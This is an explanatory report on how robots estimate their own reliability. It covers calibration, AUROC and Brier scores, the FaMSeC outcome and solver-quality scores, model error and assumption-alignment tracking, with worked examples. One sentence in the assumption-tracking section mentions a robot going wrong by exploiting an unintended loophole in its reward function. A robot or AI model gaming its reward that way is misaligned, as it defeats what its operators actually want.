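# How robots assess their own reliability, and how their reports compare with results and with human judgement

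## What a robot's self-assessment is and how its accuracy is measured

In robot self-assessment, a robot's software estimates how well the robot will do, is doing or has done a task. The estimate is usually a number or a label, such as "80% likely to succeed", and goes to whoever decides whether to leave the task to the robot. Engineers have long built narrow versions of this. A Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for estimating a vehicle's position from noisy sensor readings, also estimates its own error. Israelsen and Ahmed point out in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) that people can rely on a correctly tuned filter because simulations and sensor data confirm its error estimates. For a whole task, such as getting a parcel across a city, it is harder both to estimate the robot's performance and to check whether the estimate is accurate.

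In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot attempts 100 runs and completes 70. Before each run, it reports how confident it is that it will complete the run, and its average confidence is 90%. Its users put its chance of completing a run at 80%.

Three gaps follow from these numbers:

- Robot against results: 90% against 70%. The robot is overconfident by 20 points.
- Users against results: 80% against 70%. The users also expect too much, by 10 points, and will probably leave it some runs that they should have given to a human driver.
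- Robot against users: 90% against 80%. They differ by 10 points.

Only the outcomes of runs can show whether the robot's estimate or the users' estimate is right. The gap between the two estimates is easier to measure, because nobody has to wait for a delivery, but closing it doesn't necessarily make either one more accurate. Suppose the users read the robot's reports for a month and come to share its estimate of 90%. The robot still completes only 70 runs in 100, so the users' error has doubled, from 10 to 20 percentage points. Agreement can also come from a shared mistake, as when the robot and its dispatcher both plan from a map that doesn't show that a road is closed.

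The 70% success rate is an estimate. If the runs are independent, 70 successes in 100 give a 95% interval of about 60% to 78% for the true rate. The robot's estimate of 90% is far above this range, so 100 runs are more than enough to show that it is overconfident. They are barely enough to show that its users are overconfident too, because their estimate of 80% is just above the range.

### Reliability, trust, trustworthiness and self-confidence

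Reliability is how often a system does a stated task to a stated standard under stated conditions. For the delivery robot, it is about 70%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which studies software agents rather than robots, uses the word more broadly to cover consistency between repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and the severity of failures. It treats the plain success rate separately and calls it accuracy. The rest of this report uses the narrower sense of reliability.

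Trust is a person's belief about a system, or willingness to depend on it, whether or not that belief or willingness is justified. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) treats trust as a willingness to rely on the robot that depends partly on how proficient the person believes it is at the task. An operator who trusts a robot too much pushes it beyond its capabilities, while one who trusts it too little leaves it idle and does work it could have done.

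Trustworthiness, by contrast, belongs to the system. It consists of the properties that justify relying on the system, which here are mainly its reliability and the honesty of its reports. A system can have one without the other. A robot that completes 70% of its runs and gives low confidence to most of those it will fail is arguably better to work with than one that completes 75% and reports 99% confidence every time, at least for a dispatcher who has a spare van.

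Self-confidence is the number or label that a self-assessment produces, and the term does not imply a feeling. The form of the report affects how it can be tested. In the experiment by Conlon and colleagues, a simulated robot reported one of five confidence labels, from "very bad" to "very good". The label "good" meant that the robot would exceed the user's expectations, but it had no success rate attached. An observer can check whether "good" runs go better than "bad" ones, but can't tell whether "good" is too optimistic until someone specifies the rate it stands for.

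The idea of robot self-assessment grew out of research on trust in automation, which studied how people come to rely on machines appropriately and focused mostly on the person. In that field, "self-confidence" meant the operator's own. According to *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, a small body of research on automation that people can switch on and off suggests that trust and self-confidence together affect the decision to use it, while the automation's accuracy and the difficulty of the task do not. If that holds, improving a machine will not by itself lead people to use it better, and they need another basis for deciding when to rely on it. A 2017 survey by Israelsen and Ahmed, *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right*, collected candidates from several fields under the name "algorithmic assurances", ranging from features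 that change how an agent works to additions that do not affect its performance. Hutchins, Cummings, Draper and Hughes had already applied the idea of self-confidence to the machine in a 2015 paper on competency boundaries, the limits beyond which a system no longer does its task adequately. As Conlon and colleagues describe it, that paper treated self-confidence as an agent's belief in its ability to meet mission goals, modelled it through the agent's sensing, optimisation, verification and action, and proposed a "Trust Annunciator Panel" to show it to an operator. Israelsen and Ahmed identify a weakness in this approach, which is that human experts had to assign the confidence values beforehand for every scenario the system might meet. Other work from about the same time computed confidence for single applications, such as a robot picking parts out of a bin. The factorized framework, explained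 in the next section, was intended to generate the values automatically for a much wider class of planning problems.

### Reliable at what, by whose standard, and when

A success rate is meaningful only if success has been defined. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* with an invented example, in which an autonomous truck must deliver doughnuts across a road network without being caught by a motorcycle gang. Ground sensors give partial information about the gang's location. A human dispatcher, who has no detailed knowledge of the truck's software, can send the truck or cancel the run.

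In their scheme, an evaluator judges the agent by comparing outcomes with a benchmark, called the competency standard. The evaluator might be the dispatcher, the bakery's owner, a systems engineer or a city official. Each could reasonably choose a different standard, such as delivery time, the rate of successful deliveries, the fraction of damaged doughnuts or the number of police tickets. In self-assessment, the agent is its own evaluator, but it still needs a standard from outside.

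The three-way comparison can mislead if the robot and the person reading its report define success differently. Suppose that, out of 100 runs, the delivery robot's 70 completed runs are those that arrived within an hour, and that another 15 arrived late. If the robot's software estimates the chance of arriving at all, its average report of 90% compares with a success rate of 85%, so it is overconfident by 5 points. The dispatcher, who reads the same report as a forecast of arrival within the hour, sees an error of 20 points. Fifteen of those points come from the difference in definition, and a clearer report would remove them. Better estimation would remove only the other 5.

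The conditions attached to a self-assessment matter as much as the standard. Israelsen and colleagues give an example of a properly bounded claim: with a particular configuration and road network, the truck can avoid the gang over 80 km with 200 kg of doughnuts, driving at no more than 50 km/h, with the ground sensors at between 0 and 30 °C. The truck could also deliver bread or medical supplies under similar circumstances. But requirements added later, such as saving fuel, avoiding potholes or never exceeding the speed limit, can make a large difference if the designers did not plan for them, and so can weather that interferes with the sensors. A difference between the conditions in which a system was built or tested and those in which people use it is called distribution shift. It can degrade both the robot's performance and its self-assessment, because the software that computes the confidence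 usually relies on the same assumptions as the software that drives.

Self-assessment also differs by when it happens, since each moment serves a different decision:

| When | What the estimate draws on | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Simulated runs or past cases | Whether to send the robot, wait or use something else |
| During the task | The same, plus what has happened so far | Whether to continue, re-plan or take over |
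| After the task | The record of the run | Whether to accept the result, and whether software or hardware needs changing |

In the doughnut example, a robot that learns halfway through a run that a road is closed has a reason to assess again. Assessment is also useful after the task, because a robot often can't observe the outcome directly. It may have left the parcel at the door its cameras identified as the right one, but the customer may say it was the wrong door. The robot's judgement that the delivery succeeded is therefore an estimate with a probability, and it can be wrong like any other.

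Accuracy scores for estimates made at different times are not directly comparable. A robot that is 50 metres from the door with the parcel intact has an easier prediction to make than the same robot at the depot, and its estimates should be better for that reason alone. A claim about the accuracy of a robot's self-assessment therefore needs to state when the robot made the estimate, as well as the task and the standard.

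### Calibration and discrimination

A high self-confidence value is not evidence that the value is accurate. Israelsen and colleagues distinguish an agent's perceived competency from its actual competency. They concede that even a framework with internal cross-checks and an external standard gives limited protection against unwarranted confidence, because much of the data comes from the agent's own model of the task. If the model leaves out the gang's second motorcycle, every simulated run leaves it out too. They describe Competency Aware Machine Learning, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, which asked its research teams for measures of whether a self-assessment captures all the influences on competency, gets the effect of each influence right, and predicts competency levels accurately, and whether the agent then maintains the level it stated. The measures below address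 accurate prediction and need only a list of past tasks with a confidence value and an outcome for each.

**Calibration** is agreement between stated confidence and observed success rate. A calibrated robot succeeds at 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. Comparing averages, as in the opening example, is not enough to establish calibration. For example, a robot could report 90% confidence on half of its runs and 50% on the other half, but complete 70% of each half. Its average confidence and its success rate would both be 70%, even though every report was off by 20 points.

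Testers therefore sort the tasks into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between mean confidence and success rate in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its number of tasks. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE). The best value is zero, and the robot just described gets 0.20. ECE is the same for 20 points of overconfidence as for 20 points of underconfidence. This is a real drawback for anyone deciding how to use a robot, because overconfidence encourages people to rely on it too much, while underconfidence leads them to take over work it would have done correctly.

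**Discrimination** is the ability of a confidence score to rank successes above failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so lowering every score by 20 points doesn't change it, and it also works on labels like "good" and "bad".

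The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better. If a task has a true chance p of succeeding and the robot reports c, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The second term is zero only when c equals p, so reporting any value other than p worsens the expected score. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The first term depends only on the task, so even an honest report can't reduce it. It is largest, at 0.25, for a task that succeeds half the time.

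A robot that is bad at its job can still get a good Brier score. One that succeeds 2% of the time and always reports a 2% chance of success scores about 0.02, the same as one that succeeds 98% of the time and always reports 98%.

### A worked example

A robot makes 20 runs. On 10 of them it reports a confidence of 0.9, and 7 succeed. On the other 10 it reports 0.6, and 5 succeed.

In the 0.9 group the gap is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and in the 0.6 group it is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The groups are the same size, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the plain average of the two gaps, 0.15.

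The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. At 0.9, each of the seven successes adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each of the three failures adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 0.07 + 2.43 = 2.50. At 0.6, each of the five successes adds 0.4² = 0.16 and each of the five failures adds 0.6² = 0.36, for a total of 0.80 + 1.80 = 2.60. Dividing the combined total of 5.10 by 20 runs gives a score of 0.255. The three failures at 0.9 account for nearly half of it.

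*AUROC.* Pairing each of the 12 successes with each of the 8 failures gives 96 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 7 × 5 = 35 pairs and the lower in 5 × 3 = 15. The remaining 46 pairs are ties, which count as half each and so add 23. AUROC is therefore (35 + 23) / 96, or about 0.60.

Ties matter here because robots that report round numbers or labels produce many of them. Rabanser and colleagues' formula for this measure counts only the pairs in which the success has strictly higher confidence. It matches AUROC when no success has the same confidence as a failure. On these 20 runs it would give 35/96, or 0.36, which looks worse than guessing even though the reports carry some information. The same paper subtracts ECE and the Brier score from 1 so that higher is always better, so a "calibration" of 0.85 there means an ECE of 0.15.

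Another robot has the same 20 runs, but its software reports 0.6, its average success rate, every time. The table also includes a robot that sorts the runs as the original one did but reports 0.7 instead of 0.9 and 0.5 instead of 0.6.

| Reports on the same 20 runs | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on ten, 0.6 on ten | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 on all twenty | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
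| 0.7 on ten, 0.5 on ten | 0 | 0.230 | 0.60 |

The robot that always reports 0.6 is perfectly calibrated and beats the original on the Brier score too. For choosing between tasks it is useless. A dispatcher with time for only 10 of the 20 runs gets no help from it and can expect 6 deliveries from a random choice. With the original robot's reports the dispatcher picks the runs at 0.9 and gets 7. That is a small gain, about what one should expect from an AUROC of 0.60, but it is a gain, and it comes from the robot with the worse calibration. (The constant report does have a use: it tells the dispatcher how many spare vans to keep. Even that lasts only while the mix of tasks stays the same. In a snowy month the average drops and the report of 0.6 becomes overconfident.)

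The original robot's kind of miscalibration is also easier to fix than a constant report, which no relabelling can turn into a ranking. Anyone with a record of outcomes can relabel 0.9 as 0.7 and 0.6 as 0.5, as in the last row. The ECE there is perfect partly because the labels were fitted to the same runs used to test them.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in proportions that depend on the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues use it alone as their overall score for predictability. They present their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but this one is not entirely independent. An agent that succeeds on 95% of its tasks and reports 95% every time gets a predictability of about 0.95, even though its reports don't distinguish its successes from its failures. An agent that succeeds on 60% and reports 60% every time gets 0.76. A newer system may therefore score higher than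 an older one only because it succeeds on more tasks. Brier scores are safest for comparing two sets of reports on the same runs, and even then they should be reported with ECE and AUROC.

All three measures also apply to people. If the dispatcher writes down a probability before each run, the same formulas give the dispatcher's ECE, Brier score and AUROC, and both the robot's and the dispatcher's predictions can be compared with the results run by run. The users' single figure of 80% in the opening example doesn't allow this, because users could give the same average whether they were excellent or hopeless at telling which runs would fail.

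Small tests are less reliable than they seem. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time when it reports a confidence of 0.9 still has about a 7% chance of succeeding in 7 or fewer of 10 such runs. Chance inflates ECE in particular, because deviations in either direction count as error. A perfectly calibrated robot that reported 0.9 on ten runs and 0.6 on ten others would on average get an ECE of nearly 0.10 by chance alone. The 0.15 in the worked example is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration. A tester who wanted to be sure would need a few hundred runs, which cost far more on a physical robot than in simulation.

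## How a planning robot can compute its own confidence

Some robots plan with an explicit model of their task. Before the robot moves, its software can simulate a plan thousands of times in the model, then use the results to produce both a plan and a confidence estimate.

The model usually takes the form of a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts. The doughnut truck from the previous section can illustrate them, with the numbers that Israelsen and colleagues give it:

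- *States* are the situations that can arise. Here a state is a pair of positions on the road network, one for the truck and one for the motorcycle gang.
- *Actions* are the available choices: go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put.
- *Transition probabilities* give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. In most of the published simulations the truck reaches the junction it aims for only some of the time, for example 70%, and otherwise ends up at a different neighbouring one.
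- *Rewards* score each step. The truck loses 100 points for every step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 when it reaches its destination.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The planner searches for the policy with the highest average total reward, usually counting later rewards a little less than early ones. An exact method can find the best policy on a small network, but a large network has too many combinations of positions, so the planner has to approximate.

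### Five sources of doubt

A planned run can go badly because the planner did poor work, because the model is wrong, or because the task is hard even with a perfect plan and a perfect model. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), which Aitken, Ahmed and colleagues proposed in 2016, scores such causes separately. Its five factors, as Israelsen and colleagues describe them, are:

| Factor | What it asks | What should lower it for the truck | Worked-out computation? |
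|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Does the plan probably lead to acceptable results? | A tighter deadline, or an extra stop far from the destination | Yes |
| Solver quality | Is the planner good enough for this task? | Less computing time for the planner | Yes |
| Model quality | Does the model match the world closely enough? | A coarser division of the map into positions | Only in part |
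| Alignment with the user's intent | Do the rewards and the model express what the user wants? | Ambiguous instructions from the dispatcher | No |
| Past experience | How did similar tasks go? | Earlier failures on the same roads | No |

Israelsen and Ahmed note that work on outcome assessment and solver quality assumed the other factors were ideal, as if the robot understood the user perfectly and its model described the task exactly. Outcome assessment and solver quality are easier to compute because the planner already produces rewards and policies that can be compared. Model quality, alignment and past experience concern how someone set up the planning problem, and there is often nothing comparable to measure them against.

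Model quality is the easiest of the three to assess. A robot can log the states, actions and rewards of its past runs, and a statistical test can then measure how well the model's transition probabilities fit the log. Before the truck's first delivery on a new network, there is no log to test. Choosing a test is also an open problem when the transition probabilities are implicit in a simulator or a neural network.

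Alignment has two parts, correctness and coverage. Rewards are correct if they rank outcomes as the user would, and existing methods that infer a person's preferences from their choices could help with this. Coverage means that the model contains everything about the task that matters to the user. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique for measuring coverage. Measuring it is hard partly because many different models describe a task equally well. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so a sound measure would have to give both versions the same score.

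The difficulty with using past experience is deciding which cases are similar and how much weight to give them. Suppose fuel becomes expensive, so the gang stops chasing trucks and starts waiting in ambush at junctions that are hard to escape. Another company's truck may already have met this tactic. That truck's record should lower the doughnut truck's confidence, but there is no agreed formula for how much.

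A single overall score is still mostly an idea. Israelsen and colleagues suggest reporting either the factors side by side or just the lowest one.

### Outcome assessment, step by step

The planner's own measure of success, the average total reward, is a poor confidence report. It gives the same value to a plan that earns 42 points every time and to one that usually earns 80 but sometimes loses 110. It also has no natural scale, as the doubling example shows. Outcome assessment uses the whole spread of simulated results and compares them with a standard that the user sets:

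1. The software simulates the plan many times, drawing each next state at random from the transition probabilities.
2. It adds up the rewards in each simulated run.
3. The user sets a minimum acceptable total, z*. For the truck, z* = 0 means reaching the destination within 10 steps without capture, because ten steps at −100 use up the 1,000 points for arriving.
4. For every run above z*, the software takes the excess over z*, adds up the excesses and divides by the number of *all* runs. The result is the upper partial moment (UPM). The same calculation with the shortfalls below z* gives the lower partial moment (LPM).
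5. It converts the ratio UPM/LPM, which can be anything from zero to infinity, into a score from −1 to 1.
6. It translates the score into a verbal label.

Partial moments come from finance, where analysts use them to judge investments by gains and losses around a target. The conversion in the fifth step is

score = 2 / (1 + e^(−k·log(UPM/LPM))) − 1

where log is the natural logarithm and k sets how steeply the score changes when gains and losses are nearly equal. With k = 1 it simplifies to

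score = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

The numerator is the average margin over the user's minimum. The denominator is the average distance from that minimum in either direction.

For a worked example, take the rewards that Conlon and colleagues gave the simulated robot in their 2022 user study: 100 points for reaching the goal, a loss of 100 for falling into a crater and a loss of 1 for every move. Suppose that the software simulates 100 runs. In 80 of them the robot reaches the goal in 20 moves, for a total of +80. In the other 20 it falls into a crater on its tenth move, for a total of −110. With a minimum of 0:

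UPM = 80 × 80 / 100 = 64

LPM = 20 × 110 / 100 = 22

score = (64 − 22) / (64 + 22) = 42/86 ≈ 0.49

Conlon and colleagues label scores from −0.25 to 0.25 "fair" and scores from there up to 0.75 "good", with "very good" above that and "bad" and "very bad" at the matching negative values. This robot would report "good". (The formulas as printed in the user study lack the logarithm and treat shortfalls as negative numbers. With a minimum of 0 they can't produce a score below 0, so a robot that failed in every simulation would come out as "fair". The version above is from the 2025 paper by Israelsen and colleagues.)

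The same 100 runs give different reports if the user asks for more or less:

| Minimum acceptable total | UPM | LPM | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 104 | 12 | 0.79 | Very good |
| 0 | 64 | 22 | 0.49 | Good |
| 50 | 24 | 32 | −0.14 | Fair |
| 90 | 0 | 48 | −1 | Very bad |

Nothing about the robot changes from row to row, so the report should state the minimum along with the label.

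Israelsen and colleagues computed the score for a simulated truck that followed an exact best policy. In one typical case, over 10,000 simulated runs, the truck was captured slightly more often than it made its delivery, and the score was negative. Since no policy could do better, the low score reflected the difficulty of the roads and starting positions. They also compared three road networks, with 1,000 runs on each. On the first, the truck was certain to be captured and the score was −1. The second had a few routes to the goal, so success depended on luck in how the gang moved, and the score remained low. The third had several escape routes, and the score was considerably higher.

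### What the score leaves out

The score is not a probability, so 0.49 does not mean a 49% chance of success. The same score could also come from 50 runs at +128 and 50 at −44, or from 98 runs at about +65 and 2 at −1,100, because the partial moments are 64 and 22 in each case. The success rates are 50% and 98%, and the second plan carries a small risk of disaster. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest either using separate thresholds for gains and losses or squaring the margins in the formula, which gives large losses more weight.

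At the top of the scale, the score also doesn't reflect how far the runs exceed the minimum. If every simulated run clears it, the LPM is zero and the score is 1. A robot that beats the minimum by a single point every time would therefore report "very good", although participants in the user study were told that this meant it would *greatly* exceed expectations.

Neither problem arises if the software ignores the margins and counts only how many runs fall above and below the minimum. The ratio is then the odds of success. In the worked example, the odds are 80 to 20 and the score is 0.6. Adding 1 to the score and halving the result gives the success probability, 0.8, which can be used directly in the calibration measures of the previous section. However, this method doesn't distinguish a near miss from a severe failure. For many users, the better report is probably a plain probability with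 a separate warning about severe failures.

Another variant, generalized outcome assessment, replaces rewards with a ranked list of outcomes. Each acceptable outcome counts 1 if it is at the user's minimum, 2 if it is one rank above, and so on. Each unacceptable outcome counts 1 for every rank it falls below the minimum. The delivery robot from the previous section arrived on time in 70 runs out of 100, arrived late in 15 and never arrived in 15. If its simulations gave the same proportions and only an on-time arrival were acceptable, the upper sum would be 0.70 and the lower sum 0.15 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.45. The score would be 0.22, or "fair". If late arrivals were acceptable too, the sums would be 0.15 + 2 × 0.70 = 1.55 and 0.15, and the score would be 0.82, or "very good".

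This variant also helps when the total reward combines several aims. The truck's reward penalises time on the road, so its best policy takes risks to arrive early. A score based on total reward therefore mainly measures quick arrival, and a dispatcher who cares more about avoiding the gang would want a separate score for that.

### Solver quality

Outcome assessment evaluates whatever plan the planner produced, even if the planner stopped too early. Israelsen and colleagues give an example from the easiest of their three networks, where an unfinished policy earned less than zero in every simulated run and so scored −1. The score was a correct forecast for that policy, but a dispatcher would naturally conclude that the delivery was impossible, when the truck only needed more time to plan. The solver-quality score is meant to distinguish an impossible delivery from an unfinished plan.

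*Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, by Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), uses the example of an athlete to explain how solver quality and outcome assessment are related. A capable athlete can be so far behind that winning is nearly impossible, which corresponds to high solver quality and a poor outcome assessment. A weak and naive athlete may completely misjudge the state of the game, which corresponds to low solver quality and an outcome assessment that should not be trusted. A poor outcome assessment, however, does not cast doubt on the solver-quality score.

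The method compares the robot's plan with one from a stronger reference planner, which gets more computing time or memory than the robot can spare. The best possible plan would be an ideal reference, but if it were available, the robot would simply use it. The method has two phases.

Before deployment, engineers run the reference planner on a large set of practice tasks and record the rewards it earns. They then train a predictor, such as a small neural network, to forecast the mean and spread of those rewards from features of the task. The idea came from research on hard combinatorial problems, where similar predictors estimate how long an algorithm will take on a problem it has not yet attempted.

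On a new task, the robot simulates its own planner's policy and compares the resulting rewards with those predicted for the reference planner, which it doesn't need to run. Using rewards also lets the robot compare different kinds of planners. Their internal values can't be meaningfully compared, because an exact method assigns a value to every state, while an approximate one may consider only reachable states.

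The comparison combines three quantities:

- The Hellinger distance H measures how little two probability distributions overlap. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.
- A scale factor f divides the difference between the two average rewards by the full range of rewards seen in training. Two planners that earn 1 and 2 points with almost no variation have an H near 1, but the difference is trivial if rewards range from −1,000 to 1,000.
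- A sign is positive if the robot's planner earns more on average than the reference planner, and negative if it earns less.

Another S-shaped function then converts the product q = sign × √f × H into a score between 0 and 2, where 1 means that the two planners are equally good. The only justification for the square root is that it gave sensible results in trials.

Both papers give the final step as 2/(1 + e^(−q/5)) and state that the score levels off near q = ±1, but at q = 1 that formula gives only 1.10. Multiplying q by 5 instead of dividing gives 1.99, which fits the description. For example, if the robot's planner averages 30 points less than the reference, both have a standard deviation of 30, and training rewards spanned 400 points, then H is about 0.34, f is 0.075 and q is about −0.09. Dividing by 5 then gives a score of 0.99, while multiplying gives 0.77. The 2025 paper also prints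 the sign the wrong way round, so anyone implementing the method should use the 2018 definition.

### What the simulations showed

Both papers report the same four numerical experiments. Each experiment used Monte Carlo tree search, an approximate planner that simulates sequences of moves from the current state and updates its estimate of how good each action is. Experimenters can easily make the planner better or worse by changing its depth, which is the number of moves it looks ahead.

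In the first experiment, the network had 13 junctions and the reference planner looked 9 moves ahead. Planners with depths of 6 to 10 scored about the same as the reference, and those with depths of 1 to 3 scored much lower. In the second, the network had 45 junctions and the reference depth was 25. Only planners with depths of 22 and 28 came close to the reference, and those with depths of 7 and 10 scored very badly. A planner that is adequate for a small network can therefore fail in a larger one, and the scores reflected this.

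Oddly, the planner that looked only one move ahead scored 0.83 in the second experiment. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that planners with depths of 4 to 19 detected enough danger to delay, which lost them points, while the one-move planner kept driving. More planning doesn't always produce a better plan, so computing time alone would have been a misleading measure of solver quality.

Neither of these experiments used the learned predictor, because the experimenters simulated the reference planner directly. The third and fourth used it on the 13-junction network, with a reference depth of 8. When the truck moved as intended 75% of the time, a depth-3 planner scored slightly below the reference and a depth-1 planner scored far below it. At 25%, the depth-3 planner scored slightly above the reference and the depth-1 planner was only moderately worse. This is plausible, because looking ahead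 is less useful when the truck rarely goes where it is steered. The fourth experiment also varied how widely the search explored. The depth-1 planner scored slightly above the reference at one of the two points tested and moderately below it at the other.

The predictor was simple. The 2025 version was trained on data from 341 random road networks, and its inputs were the number of junctions and the probability that the truck moves as intended. If those inputs were the same for two networks, it made the same prediction for both, even if the gang started beside the only bridge in one of them. It also summarised rewards by their mean and spread, although the truck's rewards tended to form two clusters, one for deliveries and one for captures. In 2018 Israelsen and colleagues recommended that the predictor also estimate its own uncertainty, so that users could tell where to rely on it.

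As a further check, the 2025 paper plots the two scores for each of the 341 networks together with the result of one simulated delivery. Successes were denser where both scores were high, though some runs with low scores also succeeded by luck. This is encouraging, but the deliveries took place in the same kind of simulation that produced the scores. The plot can therefore show that the scores summarise the simulated world well, but not whether that world resembles real roads.

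### A wrong model gives a confident wrong answer

Any error in the robot's model carries over into its confidence report, as with the missing second motorcycle in the previous section. Suppose the robot in the worked example has a map that leaves out many of the craters. It still succeeds in 80 of 100 simulations, which gives a score of 0.49 and the label "good". But on the real ground it succeeds only 40 times in 100. If the rewards for success and failure stay the same, the true partial moments are 32 and 66, so the score should be −0.35 and the label "bad".

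Running more simulations makes the score more precise but doesn't correct for differences between the simulated ground and the real ground. With 100 simulated runs, random variation alone could put the score anywhere between about 0.30 and 0.68. With 10,000 runs, the range narrows to between about 0.47 and 0.51.

The solver-quality score doesn't detect the error either, because the robot's planner and the reference planner work from the same map. If they choose the same route through craters missing from the map, the score is 1.

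Errors in a model can make a robot overconfident or, if the model exaggerates the danger, underconfident. But planning adds a bias towards overconfidence, because the planner chooses whichever option looks best in the model. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose that ten routes all have a true success rate of 70%, and that the model's estimates for them are right on average but have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 78% on average, so the robot will report about 78% but succeed 70% of the time.

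An error in the robot's model does more damage when it affects some tasks more than others. If the model assumes too much grip on every road, the robot may be overconfident everywhere but still rank its runs correctly. The scores can then be corrected by relabelling them using a record of outcomes, as in the previous section's example. A crater field missing from the model is worse, because the robot gives high confidence to the routes that cross it. This makes the ranking wrong, and relabelling the scores can't correct that.

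In FaMSeC, as Israelsen and colleagues describe it, the model-quality factor is the intended safeguard. A low value should cast doubt on both solver quality and outcome assessment, since both depend on the model. This is sensible, but the factor needs data from real runs, so it is weakest on a new task in a new place.

### Comparing predictions with what happens

One partial answer is to keep checking the model while the robot works. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, present an algorithm called Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment. During the task, a fast statistical test compares the robot's observations with its model's predictions, and a large enough mismatch triggers a new confidence assessment, which simulates the rest of the run. The test takes much less computation than repeating that simulation after every move.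 They tried the algorithm in a simulated delivery task.

If the truck has a 90% chance of reaching the junction it aims for, according to the model, one wrong turn is unremarkable. Three wrong turns in a row would have a probability of 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If that happens, either something very unlikely has occurred or the model is wrong, perhaps because the road is icy or a wheel is damaged.

Such a test shows that the model doesn't fit, but not necessarily why. If the software then simulates the rest of the run with the old transition probabilities, it starts from a more accurate position but predicts what happens next with the same errors. The new report improves only as far as the robot can correct the model or lower its confidence because of the mismatch. The test also detects some errors too late, since a robot with a wrong map may see nothing unusual until it reaches the first crater,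 which in this task is enough to end the run.

### Assumption-alignment tracking

Gautam, Cao, Goodrich, Crandall and colleagues take a different approach, which they call assumption-alignment tracking. Designers list the assumptions under which the robot's algorithms should work and write a check for each one. The robot then runs the checks in the conditions where it is operating. According to Israelsen and colleagues, each check returns yes or no, depending on whether an assumption the robot needs for its task holds.

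For the truck, the list might include these assumptions:

- the truck fits on every road on the map;
- its estimate of its own position is accurate;
- the ground sensors are within their working temperature range;
- the onboard computer can finish planning in time.

Unlike a simulation, a check can cover something that the planning model leaves out. Suppose that the ground sensors work properly between 0 and 30 °C and that the MDP doesn't include temperature. On a 38 °C day, the simulated runs come out as they would on a mild day, so the outcome score doesn't change, but a temperature check fails before the truck leaves the depot. An engineer can also learn what is wrong from the failed check, which wouldn't be possible from a drop in a single score.

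Israelsen and colleagues raise several objections. A sophisticated robot depends on an enormous number of assumptions, and the programs to check them all could need more computing power than the planner. Designers can't know in advance which assumptions will matter or foresee every way one might fail. A failed assumption may also change the chance of success without deciding the result, as when the truck gets through because the gang's motorcycles break down. And a robot can go wrong even when every assumption holds, by exploiting an unintended loophole in its reward function. Israelsen and colleagues argue for these objections but don't test the two methods against each other.

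The objection about unforeseen failures is the most serious, but it applies to FaMSeC too. A robot can't check an assumption that nobody wrote down, and FaMSeC's simulated runs don't include hazards that nobody modelled. Even an assumption that is easy to list, such as "the map shows every crater", helps little if the robot can't confirm it from the depot. A dated map or a recent survey by another robot would be only indirect evidence.

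The objection that assumption tracking takes too much work seems weaker. Designers don't need to check everything for the method to be useful, and reading a thermometer takes almost no work compared with simulating thousands of deliveries. A robot could run a few quick checks for the most likely failures alongside an outcome score, and the dispatcher would disregard the score if a check failed. Israelsen and colleagues present FaMSeC as a complement to assumption tracking.

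Yes-or-no checks don't produce a probability on their own. A dispatcher who learns that 18 of 20 assumptions hold still doesn't know whether to send the truck, because the two failures might not matter or might make the run fail. To turn the answers into a success rate, someone needs a record of how earlier runs went when particular checks failed. Twenty checks have more than a million possible combinations of answers, so no fleet will ever encounter them all, and any practical method has to generalise from the combinations on record.

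## How learned controllers estimate their own success

The planning methods need a model that the robot can simulate, which many newer robots lack. Engineers instead train a neural network to imitate recorded demonstrations by turning camera images directly into movements. The most general kind is the vision-language-action model, which takes images and a written instruction, such as "put the lid on the pot", produces the arm's next movement, and then repeats the process with new images. Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, report that success rates are as high as 80–90% on tasks from training, but only 30–60% on new tasks without further training. A confidence estimate would therefore be most useful on new tasks, although it is also hardest to get right on them.

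A learned controller that has no model to simulate must estimate its success from its own network's signals or from a second network trained on past successes and failures. Researchers developed many of these methods on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Classifiers are much easier to test than robots because researchers can immediately check whether each answer is right.

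### Output probabilities

A classifier computes a raw score for each class. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the total of the exponentiated scores, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. The simplest confidence score is the largest of these numbers.

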